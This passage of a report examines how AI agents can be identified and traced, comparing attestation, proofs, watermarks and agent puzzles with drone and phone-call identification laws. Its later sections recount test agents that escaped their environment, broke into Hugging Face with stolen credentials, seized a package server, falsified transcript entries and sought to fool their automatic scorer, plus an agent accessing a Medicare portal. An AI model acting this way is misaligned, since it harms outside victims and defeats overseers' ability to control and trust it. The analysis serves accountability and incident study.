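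The 100% detection rate for a replaced model is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated attacker never tries to falsify the model's name. A program compares the name of the running model with the approved name, which takes 0.2 microseconds, far too little time to hash a file of weights. A software company could deceive the city by running the cheap model and reporting the name of the expensive one. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI can't detect false reports from a compromised machine.

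The simulation also had each organisation check its own agent before the agent acted, but none checked a stranger's agent, which is the check that would matter most to the permit office. The researchers' released software does let a recipient check the sender, but their results don't come from it. The experiment is better evidence that the software company could use ATI to catch a careless employee or an intruder who changes its agents.

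### Proving the computation itself

With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, the city would not have to trust either the software company or the chip. The method lets a party show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. The software company would publish a hash of the model's weights, run the model, and send the city the answer with a proof. The city could then check that the answer came from those weights without seeing them. The laboratory would still need to confirm that the hash belongs to the advertised model.

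A zero-knowledge proof of a model's answer has to account for every arithmetic operation used to produce it. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) that it writes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 3 trillion operations to write 200 tokens. Jin and colleagues call zero-knowledge proofs "prohibitive" for verifying models and treat protected hardware as the efficient alternative. In their tests, the hardware made answers 25% to 38% slower, a delay most users of a permit office would never notice.

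*Binding Agent ID* (2025) applies the method to an agent's program. Its proof shows that data came from a particular server over an encrypted connection, and that the program processed the data correctly. The roofer's agent could use this to prove that the figure of 40 boards came from the supplier's website and that the program copied it correctly onto the form. If the data were an answer from the laboratory's server, the proof would show that it came from that server, but not which of the laboratory's models wrote it.

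Otsuka and colleagues describe another approach, SVIP, which is intended to build the evidence into the model. This should show that a specific model produced a specific output, whereas a hardware report on the agent's program shows only which code was running.

### Looking for a substitute from the outside

The firm could also question its agent and judge from the answers whether the agent runs the advertised model. This is black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. It doesn't require the software company's cooperation or special hardware.

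Test scores can reveal that an agent runs a much weaker model than it claims, but a similar model is much harder to detect. *Proof-of-Agentness* gave eight language models the same 100 reading questions. Two models answered every question correctly, two scored 99%, and the others scored 98%, 96%, 95% and 85%. If those were the models' true success rates, the weakest would have a 4% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly, so a short test would usually expose an agent that passed it off as one of the best. Telling a 99% model from a 98% model would take about 1,500 questions, even if the tester accepted a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. Comparing wording as well as scores could reduce this number, because two models can phrase the same correct answer differently.

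A low error rate in such a test wouldn't mean much if the software company could recognise the questions, because it could send those to the expensive model and everything else to the cheap one. Xie and colleagues describe malicious routers that similarly tamper with messages only when a chosen keyword appears or after a certain number of requests. An auditor who sends a limited number of tests may see nothing wrong. An honest agent could also fail, since new standing instructions or a routine update can change how it answers.

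The city is in a worse position than the firm because it receives a completed form, which two competent models would probably fill in identically.

### A watermark and a live test

A watermark could make a single answer stronger evidence of which model produced it. The developer makes its model favour certain word patterns that readers don't notice but a program can detect. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a kind of watermark that anyone can look for but only the developer can add.

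Under AgentDID, an agent first registers an identifier on a blockchain. It then asks an issuer for a credential that names its model. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt, looks for the model's watermark in the reply and signs the credential if it finds one. When the agent later contacts another agent, the other side checks the credential and gives it two live tests:

- In the readiness test, the agent has to complete a small task before a deadline, such as summarising a text, looking up the date and computing a hash.
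- In the context test, the agent sends a hash of the conversation so far, which the other side compares with its own.

The watermark shows only that text from the named model reached the issuer that day. An operator could forward the issuer's prompt to the genuine model, collect the credential, and use a cheaper model from then on. The live tests wouldn't catch this, because they don't check for the watermark again and a cheaper model could pass them. They show that the agent is working, can use its tools and hasn't lost track of the conversation. They might help the permit office notice if an agent restarted halfway through an application and forgot which permit it was amending.

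Xu and colleagues measured speed and cost but not how often the watermark detector makes mistakes, and their security proof assumes the watermark is secure. Registering an agent took about 15 seconds and would have cost an estimated $0.88. The credential check and the two live tests together took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair of agents or 50 pairs used the system at once. The credential check alone took about 6.5 seconds, mostly spent waiting for the blockchain. These delays are tolerable before a long collaboration but slow for an agent that only needs an inspection date.

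### Is there a language model at all?

Some website operators may not care which model an agent runs, as long as it runs one. A script can submit thousands of junk forms for almost nothing, whereas an agent uses paid computing time whenever it reads a page and decides what to do. *Proof-of-Agentness* compares this expense to the small amount of human attention needed to solve a CAPTCHA, and proposes a puzzle that language models can solve easily but simple scripts can't.

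The website's server starts with a private list of invented facts, such as laboratory measurements. It inserts these into a prepared report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, along with irrelevant numbers and early impressions that the report later corrects. The visitor then has to use the text to answer a question, such as which of two substances had the higher value. The server can look up the answer in its list.

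The eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly between them. A simple script that looked for words near those in the question got 21% right, and another that searched for fixed sentence patterns got 4%. The models typically took between 1.4 and 6.1 seconds and used an average of 1,647 tokens. The server took about a third of a millisecond to write a question and check the answer.

A 21% success rate is too high if a script can keep trying, because five independent attempts would give it about a 69% chance of passing at least once. If the site required three correct answers in a row, the script's chance would fall to about 1%, but roughly one genuine agent in ten would fail. Other scripts might also pass more often than these two. The server drew its questions from 40 prepared reports. A programmer who collected enough of them could write rules for each, so the site would have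 to keep replacing the reports.

A correct answer is evidence that a language model helped produce it. But the visitor could pay a model to answer and let a script do the rest, so a site that asks only once makes abuse just slightly more expensive. A patient person could also answer, although a short deadline would rule out most people. The puzzle alone therefore can't show whether a visitor falls under a law that requires machines to identify themselves, or whether a real person is behind the account.

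*Proof-of-Agentness* also tried to recognise agents without asking them anything. Twelve people, several scripts and three kinds of agent made 720 visits to a test shopping website. The researchers recorded 40 features, such as clicks, scrolling, pauses and the size of the browser window, and trained four programs to classify the visitors. The programs were right 95.8% of the time on average. The best made no mistakes in 600 test visits, but two others mistook about 13% of the scripts' visits for agents' visits.

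These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on a public website. The programs were tested on a shopping task they hadn't seen, but they had seen all the scripts and agents in training. They also recognised all 24 human visits in the test, but only four people made those visits. A new agent, or a script written to pause and scroll like an agent, could be harder to classify.

The proposal combines its evidence into a score from 0 to 100. A visitor can get 100 either by solving the puzzle or by presenting a verified declaration that it is an agent, such as a Web Bot Auth signature. A script with an agent's private key would therefore also score 100.

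## Where must machines already identify themselves by law?

Signing web requests is voluntary, but the law already requires some other machines to identify themselves. US drones must broadcast an identifier while they fly, and US phone companies must sign calling numbers. In the EU and California, some AI systems must tell people that they aren't human.

| Law | What it discloses | Who receives this | Proof the law requires |
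|---|---|---|---|
| US Remote ID rule | An identifier for the drone, where it is and where its pilot is | Anyone nearby with a receiver | None |
| US call authentication rules | The calling number and how well the phone company knows its customer | The phone company of the person being called | The phone company's signature |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | That the other side is an AI | The person dealing with it | None |
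| California's bot law | That the other side is a bot | The person dealing with it | None |

### What a drone has to broadcast

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, published its Remote ID rule in January 2021. Pilots had until 16 September 2023 to comply, according to *Brennan v. Dickson* (2023), a law journal article. A drone can have Remote ID built in, or its owner can attach a small module that does the broadcasting. The FAA requires slightly different fields for each:

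| Field | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number or session ID | Serial number of the module |
| Drone | Position, altitude and velocity | Position, altitude and velocity |
| Pilot | Position and altitude of the control station | Position and altitude of the launch point |
| Emergency status | Yes | No |
| Time | Yes | Yes |

A serial number stays the same on every flight, so a neighbour who writes it down on Monday can recognise the drone on Friday. A session ID is a temporary code that replaces the serial number, so the neighbour can't connect Friday's code with Monday's. Drones that identify themselves through a module can't use a session ID in place of the serial number.

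Neither identifier contains a name. The FAA keeps the register of owners and can use the identifier to find the owner and tell the police. According to the National Law Review, due process still applies to such disclosures, and the rule otherwise gives nobody access to an operator's non-public personal information. The neighbour therefore can't look up who the pilot is, but can see where the pilot is standing, so withholding the name doesn't stop an angry neighbour from walking over.

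Tyler Brennan, a drone user, and the retailer RaceDayQuads sued over the FAA's Remote ID rule in March 2021. The D.C. Circuit decided the case, often called *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*, as *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022). Brennan argued that making him broadcast his location amounted to a search without a warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids, and that the FAA had acted arbitrarily in making the rule. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule* reports that the judges unanimously rejected both arguments. They held that drone pilots generally can't reasonably expect the location of their drone systems to stay private during a flight.

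Brennan challenged the rule as written, not a particular use of the data. The rule doesn't permit government bodies to store the broadcasts, so a police force that kept a year of them and searched for one pilot would raise a different question. The FAA had also proposed making drones report over the internet, which would have made a central record of flights much easier to build, but its *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) dropped that requirement.

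### Why a drone's broadcast needs a signature

The fields a drone must broadcast don't include a signature, so somebody with a cheap transmitter can broadcast another drone's serial number, or report a drone above an airport where there isn't one. A receiver can't tell these messages from real ones. The police might look up the serial number and visit an owner whose drone hadn't flown that day. A web agent can put a false name in its User-Agent header just as easily.

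The IETF has a set of standards for fixing this, the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP). Wiethuechter, Card and Moskowitz (2024), in *DRIP Entity Tag (DET) Authentication Formats and Protocols for Broadcast Remote Identification*, specify the signed messages. In outline, the system works like this:

1. The operator generates a pair of keys for the drone. Part of the drone's identifier is a hash of the public key, so nobody can use that identifier with a different key.
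2. A registry records the identifier and signs a statement that ties it to the public key.
3. In flight, the drone broadcasts the registry's statement from time to time, along with its usual messages.
4. The drone also broadcasts signatures that cover those messages.
5. The receiver checks the registry's statement with the registry's public key, then checks the drone's signatures with the key in the statement.

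A park ranger can run these checks without an internet connection, because the receiver can store the registry's key beforehand. A message in the oldest Bluetooth format has room for about 25 bytes and a typical signature takes 64, so the drone has to spread each signature over several messages. To save space, it can sign a list of hashes of its recent messages instead of signing each one.

The identifier can also serve as the session ID, so a pilot could use a new one for each flight and the ranger could still confirm that a registry had accepted it.

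DRIP shows that the registered holder of an identifier signed the messages, but a modified drone can sign a false position. An impostor can also record genuine messages and replay them, though the time and position in them will soon stop matching what the ranger sees in the sky. The larger problem is that the FAA's rule doesn't require signatures, so a receiver can't treat an unsigned message as fake when honest drones may send them too.

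It is hard to say how well Remote ID works because counting drones by their broadcasts misses the ones that don't comply.

### How phone companies sign a caller's number

If the roofer's agent phones the permit office instead of using its website, the clerk's screen displays a number, but the caller's equipment can supply any number, including a bank's. Displaying a false number is called spoofing. Some spoofing is legitimate, such as when a business displays its main number on all outgoing calls.

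The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires phone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN on networks that carry calls by internet protocol. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, describes how it works. The caller's phone company attaches a signed statement containing the calling number and a level of assurance, along with the address of its public key. Other companies pass both along with the call. The permit office's phone company fetches the key, checks the signature, and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

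The level of assurance, called an attestation, is A, B or C:

| Level | What the phone company claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's right to the number | A firm uses the number that the phone company assigned to it |
| B | It put the call on the network and can identify its customer, but hasn't verified the right to the number | A firm displays a number that it got from another phone company |
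| C | It has no relationship with the caller, or can't meet the conditions for A or B | The call arrived from abroad |

A phone company needs a certificate from one of 11 approved authorities to sign calls. To get a certificate, it must hold a token from the system's administrator, which follows policies set by an industry body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority. Certificates expire, and the company must show its token again to renew them.

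The software company probably buys phone service in bulk for all its contractors. Its phone company knows the software company and the number, and can sign the call at level A without knowing of the roofing firm. The clerk also wouldn't learn that the voice is an AI. The FCC wrote in 2025 that call authentication often doesn't let people know who is calling.

If the software company displays the roofing firm's own number, the call normally gets a B, because a different phone company assigned that number. The company that assigned the number can remedy this with a delegate certificate, which certifies who else may use it. The FCC proposes accepting these certificates as proof in some cases involving resellers. The certificates delegate only the right to display a number.

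### How many unwanted calls carry a valid signature

TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, reports that 17% of confirmed spoofed calls in the first half of 2026 carried an A-level attestation. The FCC cites Numeracle, another company in the business, which found that 48% of illegal calls did.

The two figures measure different things. A caller with no right to a number should never get level A, so TNS's 17% are mistakes or lies by phone companies. But a fraudster can rent a number legitimately, and his phone company can then correctly sign his calls at level A, because the signature covers his right to the number, not what he plans to say. Some of Numeracle's 48% are probably such calls. Better checks on numbers would reduce the 17% but do little to stop fraudsters who rent their numbers legitimately.

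The signatures still help somewhat in identifying robocalls (automated calls, many of them scams). TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that 1.6% of calls signed at level A were robocalls, compared with 3.8% at level B and 7.8% at level C. A screening program can use that difference, as long as it doesn't treat an A as proof of honesty. Among the ten companies whose signed calls included the highest share of robocalls, 71% of all calls carried an A. These figures come from vendors with a commercial interest in the subject, but the FCC relies on similar figures and reaches the same conclusion.

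The bad signatures occur partly because the technical standard lets each phone company decide what counts as a right to use a number. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom signed 3,978 spoofed robocalls at level A, all carrying a fake recording of President Biden's voice. The FCC found that Lingo had accepted its customer's word about the numbers. Numeracle points out that phone companies have an incentive to do this because they earn money from the volume of calls, regardless of whether the calls are honest.

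The Governance Authority could stop a company from signing by revoking its token. The FCC reports that the Authority has never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative, except when a company failed to pay its fees or to supply the revenue figures used to calculate them. Companies that drew complaints about improper signatures corrected the problem and kept or recovered their tokens. STI-GA (2026), the Authority's own report on 2025, says the Authority reacted "quickly and appropriately" that year, but to changes the government had started. As far as the FCC knows, the Authority has never suspended or removed any of the organisations that issue certificates.

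Many calls also arrive unsigned. TransNexus found that 54.8% of calls arrived signed in August 2026, the highest share it had seen. TNS estimates that about 85% of the calls the seven largest carriers exchange with other carriers are signed, compared with around 20% for smaller carriers. Older switching equipment strips out signatures, so a call that starts with an A-level attestation can arrive without one.

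### When an AI has to say that it is one

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which sets transparency duties, has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed some of the Act's rules, although many businesses assumed it had postponed everything. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that it moved the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) reports that it deferred only certain duties under Article 50. The main one is the duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking duty.

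Under the article's first paragraph, companies that provide AI systems meant to deal directly with people must design them so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, and some systems used against crime are exempt. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

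If the permit office were in an EU city and the roofer's agent phoned the clerk, the agent would have to make clear that it was an AI. "Hello, I'm an AI assistant" would probably be enough. The agent wouldn't have to name the software company or the roofing firm, or prove anything about either. If it filled in the form on the city's website instead, the duty probably wouldn't apply, because the article protects people and the agent would be dealing only with a server.

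If the agent's synthetic voice contained a machine-readable mark that survived the phone line, the office's software could eventually detect that a machine was speaking, even if the agent didn't say so. But the mark wouldn't have to identify the agent's operator or principal.

California's bot law is older and narrower. As passed in 2018, it forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California if the user intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity and deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Users are not liable if they clearly and conspicuously disclose that the account is a bot. The law took effect in July 2019.

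This law wouldn't cover the roofer's agent, because the agent isn't selling the permit office anything or asking for its vote, and nobody at the firm means to deceive the clerk. A phone call also isn't "online" under the law's definition. A shopkeeper whose sales bot never mentions that it is a bot may also be acting legally, unless somebody can prove he meant to deceive customers.

Both laws cover only whether the other side is software or a person, and they require no proof of the answer. Suppose a fraudster's bot contacts the permit office and says, "I'm an AI assistant calling for the roofing firm." It has made the disclosure that Article 50 requires, but its claim to represent the firm, which the clerk most needs to check, is false. Other laws forbid the fraud, but the disclosure doesn't help her detect it.

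### What the law does about those who don't comply

A legal requirement to broadcast Remote ID won't make a smuggler switch it on. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), a pilot whose drone stops broadcasting must land it as soon as practicable, but nobody else can force it to land by refusing to carry its signal. An officer who happens to see a drone that isn't broadcasting has reason to be suspicious, though it may be flying lawfully in an area where the FAA allows drones without Remote ID. The officer must still find the pilot, without the broadcast that would have shown where to look.

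Phone calls are different because a call must pass through other companies, and the FCC can order those companies to refuse it. Every phone company must file details of its efforts against robocalls in an FCC database, and the others may accept calls only from companies listed there. Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* that the FCC removed eight companies on 13 November 2026 and the rest of the industry had two days to block their calls. Phone companies have 24 hours to answer requests for help in tracing suspected illegal calls, and these eight had failed to answer. The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies since January 2025, compared with the 10,872 listed in April 2026.

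Removing companies could have a large effect because a few carry most of the illegal calls. In an analysis the FCC cites, 25 carriers accounted for 80% of them. But the owner of a removed company can start another, so the FCC proposes that phone companies ask each company that sends them calls who owns it, and whether regulators have investigated those owners or other companies they have led. Meanwhile, the calls continue. WGMD's *Attorney General Brown Joins Push For Stronger Robocall Protections* reports that state attorneys general counted more than 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts to Americans in one year.

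The FCC proposes refusing every unsigned call on internet-protocol networks. Refusing all unsigned calls today would block almost half of the calls in TransNexus's figures, most of them presumably honest. So a missing signature isn't yet good evidence against a caller, despite the legal duty to sign.

Stricter rules also burden the people who comply. Another FCC plan would have phone companies collect a name, physical address, government ID number and second phone number from every new and renewing customer. According to Bode (2026), in *shaken/stir*, sixteen groups objected that this would badly damage privacy. A person hiding from a violent partner may have good reason to withhold these details, and the requirement wouldn't stop a committed fraudster from supplying somebody else's.

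If a law made agents sign their web requests, the roofer's software company would be in much the same position as a phone company. It would be vouching for its own paying customers, and it would have little reason to turn away bad ones unless somebody checked its signatures and could cut it off.

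## How is an agent traced when it did not identify itself?

Suppose the permit office learns on Friday that somebody cancelled permit 4417 on Tuesday at 9.40. The request had no signature or delegation token, only the username and password of the office manager, who says she was on a ladder at the time. The city has to trace the sender from the evidence left behind, and other organisations hold most of it.

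The city's log records the time, the account, the network address and the pages the visitor opened. The address belongs to a cloud provider, which knows who was renting it at 9.40 but will probably want a court order before telling the city. If the customer was the software company, its records may show which contractor's agent was running on that machine. The AI laboratory may also have a record of the account that sent text to its model. The fullest evidence is the agent's transcript, which records what the agent read, reasoned and did.

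| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server log | The outside party | What the visitor did, when, and with which login | A stolen login points to its owner |
| Network address | The outside party, with the renter's name at the hosting company | Which machine sent the request | The machine may only have passed the request on |
| Account record | The company that runs the model | Which customer was using the model | There is none if the operator runs its own copy of the model |
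| Transcript | Usually the operator | What the agent was asked to do and how it went about it | Parts may be missing or false |
| Behaviour in the browser | The outside party | Whether the visitor resembles a known kind of agent | Many operators use the same kind of agent |

### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

The city can study the visitor's behaviour without asking anyone for help. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, the programs that sorted visits to a small test shopping site were right 95.8% of the time on average.

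That accuracy would be less useful on a site where agents are rare. Suppose agents make 1,000 of every 100,000 visits, and a program correctly classifies 95.8% of the visits from each kind of visitor. It would flag 958 of the agents' visits. If it labelled every misclassified person or script as an agent, it would also flag 4,158 of their visits, so fewer than one in five flagged visits would come from an agent. The city could use the result to choose which visits to investigate first, but it would be poor evidence against any one visitor.

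The method also depends on how the agent connects, because an agent that operates a browser exposes its clicks, scrolling and browser settings, while one that calls a site's programming interface directly exposes little beyond the request itself. Even a correct result identifies only a kind of software. The roofer's and the plumber's agents are the same product, so they would probably scroll the same way.

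### How OpenAI found that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its internal systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face described the attacker as an autonomous agent system but couldn't say whose it was. The company didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested it might have been either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without safeguards. It reported the attack to the police.

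Both suggestions were wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had never released, so even a perfect catalogue of how public models behave wouldn't have included it.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the company made the connection:

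| Date | Event | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | It knows that agents did it, but not whose |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI thinks it may be a victim |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its research systems | OpenAI traces this to ExploitGym, but not yet to Hugging Face |
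| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public learns who ran the agents |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks this out as his favourite detail. (His timeline, which he built from a conference talk by OpenAI, puts the company's first inquiry under 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.)

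The matching credentials only made it possible that the companies were investigating the same attack, but two other details made it much more likely. Hugging Face had found the hostname of an OpenAI server that supplied software packages to the agents. It had also found an account that OpenAI already knew its agents had been using to store files, at a third company that OpenAI calls Organization 1.

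OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source seven days after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. On 20 July, Axios's *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an "AI agent framework". OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models the next day.

### What each company could know alone

Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack. Its first disclosure mentions more than 17,000 events. According to skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on a code sandbox. The recovered record starts on 9 July, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's own systems.

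The record showed what the agents had done much more clearly than who was running them. The agents worked through many short-lived sandboxes and sent instructions through public web services, so network addresses led to those services. They also used leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, so some account records pointed to people who had nothing to do with the attack. The OpenAI hostname was a much better clue. OpenAI's report doesn't say when Hugging Face found it, or whether anyone there recognised it before the two companies spoke.

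Hugging Face tried to examine the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to an open model on its own machines, and says this let it finish in hours what would usually take days.

Asking the companies that sell access to models to search their customer accounts might not have worked either, because no customer was running these agents. The relevant records were in OpenAI's research systems.

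OpenAI's records contained evidence of the attack while it was happening. The agents were using OpenAI's package server as a message board, and on 11 July they posted Hugging Face's stolen credentials there. Hugging Face said nothing publicly until five days later, and apparently nobody at OpenAI had noticed the credentials by then.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to stop the agents, which is the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the package server. OpenAI rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By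 then, its security staff had twice investigated what these tests were doing, so a lack of identification doesn't explain why the tests continued. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### What the transcripts added

The most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two people, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, to OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

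The agents chose their own names on the board. One had the same task as the agent that started the board, and picked its name so that others could tell the two apart. Nothing tied these names to a key or an account, so the investigators had to match messages with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. To test their collection of transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

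They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Hugging Face could hardly have worked this out from its own logs.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the agents' motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the inference, from an account of the attack, that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR found that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to fool the scorer that would work for all of them. An investigator who knew only what the agents had taken could easily have concluded that they just wanted the answers.

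But transcripts aren't perfect evidence. At least 96 of the ones METR examined, or about 7%, contained false entries that the agents had made. An agent could appear to run one command while running another. In one test, the command in the transcript should have produced "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and obvious, and setting up the trick left visible traces. But the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler cases.

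OpenAI's report, published the same day, says that none of the manipulation OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two reports mean different logs. A court or regulator relying on such transcripts would need to know which logs the agents could alter.

METR's evidence had other gaps:

- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, so the collection covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.
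- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The team had to estimate those, and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had again gained administrator access. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed or deleted messages, but can't exclude it.
- There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and the team couldn't be sure that it reported honestly on the others.

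METR also didn't examine how OpenAI responded. The account of what happened there between 17 and 20 July therefore comes from OpenAI itself, although the company had outside advisers check its key findings.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

OpenAI took much longer to trace and report another case. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

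| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Who connected it to OpenAI | OpenAI, with evidence from Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| When | 20 July | August |
| When the other side heard from OpenAI | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from first access to notice | 9 days | 84 days |

Hugging Face had noticed and announced the attack, so OpenAI knew which victim to contact when it found suspicious files. In Australia, the connection depended on OpenAI finding the access in its own records.

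The 84 days consist of two delays. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to discover the access, depending on when in August it did so, and then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better records might have shortened the first delay, but they would not have shortened the second, because OpenAI already knew about the access by then. By contrast, it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials.

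### Which records would shorten the search?

The operator could start by giving every running copy of an agent its own credential. OpenAI's agents shared one login for the package server by design, until responders removed it from new runs in early July. The server's login records therefore didn't show which of those agents had logged in. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a standard under which a system checks a running process and then issues it a short-lived credential. With such credentials, the roofing firm's software company wouldn't have to read every transcript to find the copy that cancelled the permit.

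The operator should also record each outgoing request at the edge of its network, with the exact time and which copy of the agent sent it. If the city reported a suspicious request at 9.40 and 12 seconds, the software company could look up that second in its records. An agent's own transcript is a poor substitute because the agent may be able to tamper with it.

A log is harder to alter if each entry includes a hash of the one before. If somebody later changes 14 boards to 40, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. Whoever controls the log could recompute all the later hashes, so the software company would also need to send the latest one to an outsider, perhaps an auditor, every few minutes. The auditor could then tell if the company rewrote older entries. But the hashes don't help if an entry was false to begin with, like the false commands in METR's transcripts. To catch those,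 an investigator needs a second record from a place the agent can't reach.

Victims and developers could also compare evidence sooner. Hugging Face disclosed that it had extracted technical traces of the attack, but it didn't list them. If it had sent hashes of the stolen credentials to the main AI developers on 16 July, each developer could have hashed the credentials in its own files and looked for a match. Developers with no match would have learned nothing useful about the stolen credentials. OpenAI might have found the connection up to four days earlier, although a simple search could still have missed the match because the agents often broke files into hundreds of encoded pieces before posting them.

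Somebody also has to look at the records. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate already knowing the details of the attack. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

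Standards bodies have started to discuss what such records should contain. The IETF meeting in November 2026 included a "birds of a feather" session on Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. The IETF often uses these sessions to judge whether to form a working group on a subject. Flanagan, who wrote about the meeting, argues that knowing which parties were involved, what authority each had and what they did would help settle who should bear the consequences of a mistake. For the permit, the record might name the running copy, the agent that started it, the roofing firm, the token that gave the copy authority and the change the copy made to the form.

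A record of delegation would have been less informative about the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents organised much of it among themselves. METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent. No login server had issued tokens for those assignments, so an official record would have shown hundreds of separate agents, each working on its own test for OpenAI.

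Flanagan also worries about what detailed records would reveal about ordinary users, such as a medical condition or a search for a new job. One way to limit this would be for the agent to give the city only a random reference number, different for each request, while the software company keeps the details. The city could quote the number to the company if something went wrong, but couldn't use it to follow the office manager around the web.

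### Would an identifier have helped?

If the requests to Hugging Face had carried a valid OpenAI signature, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it noticed the attack. The two companies wouldn't have had to discover by chance that they held the same credentials. This is a good argument for identifiers, assuming the agents would have used them.

Signing is unlikely to have identified these agents. OpenAI had put them in an environment that was supposed to be closed, so it had little reason to give them a signing key to identify themselves to outside websites. The agents had found a way out and were using other people's logins. An agent that controls its own signing key can also leave its requests unsigned, which wouldn't have stood out while so few agents sign theirs.

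An identifier would be more dependable if the operator's network equipment added it to every outgoing request, regardless of what the agent did. The hostname that Hugging Face found worked a little like this, since it pointed to OpenAI even though nobody had meant it as a label. METR saw agents trying to deceive the automatic scorer but didn't see them reason about hiding from people, so those agents might have left such a label alone. A human attacker would be more likely to find and remove it.

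The label on an agent's request is normally lost when the request passes through another service. If an agent asks a screenshot service to open a page, for example, the service sends a new request without the label. Hugging Face would have had to get the service's logs and trace the request back from there, perhaps through several more services. The labelling equipment would also have to cover every route out of the network, but OpenAI didn't know about the route its agents used. If it had known, it could have closed the route instead of labelling the requests that came through it.

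In the Medicare case, a label could have let the Australian government find the access in its own logs without waiting for OpenAI. But someone would still have had to search the logs for it, and an agent that logged in with a person's account might not have looked unusual enough to prompt a search.

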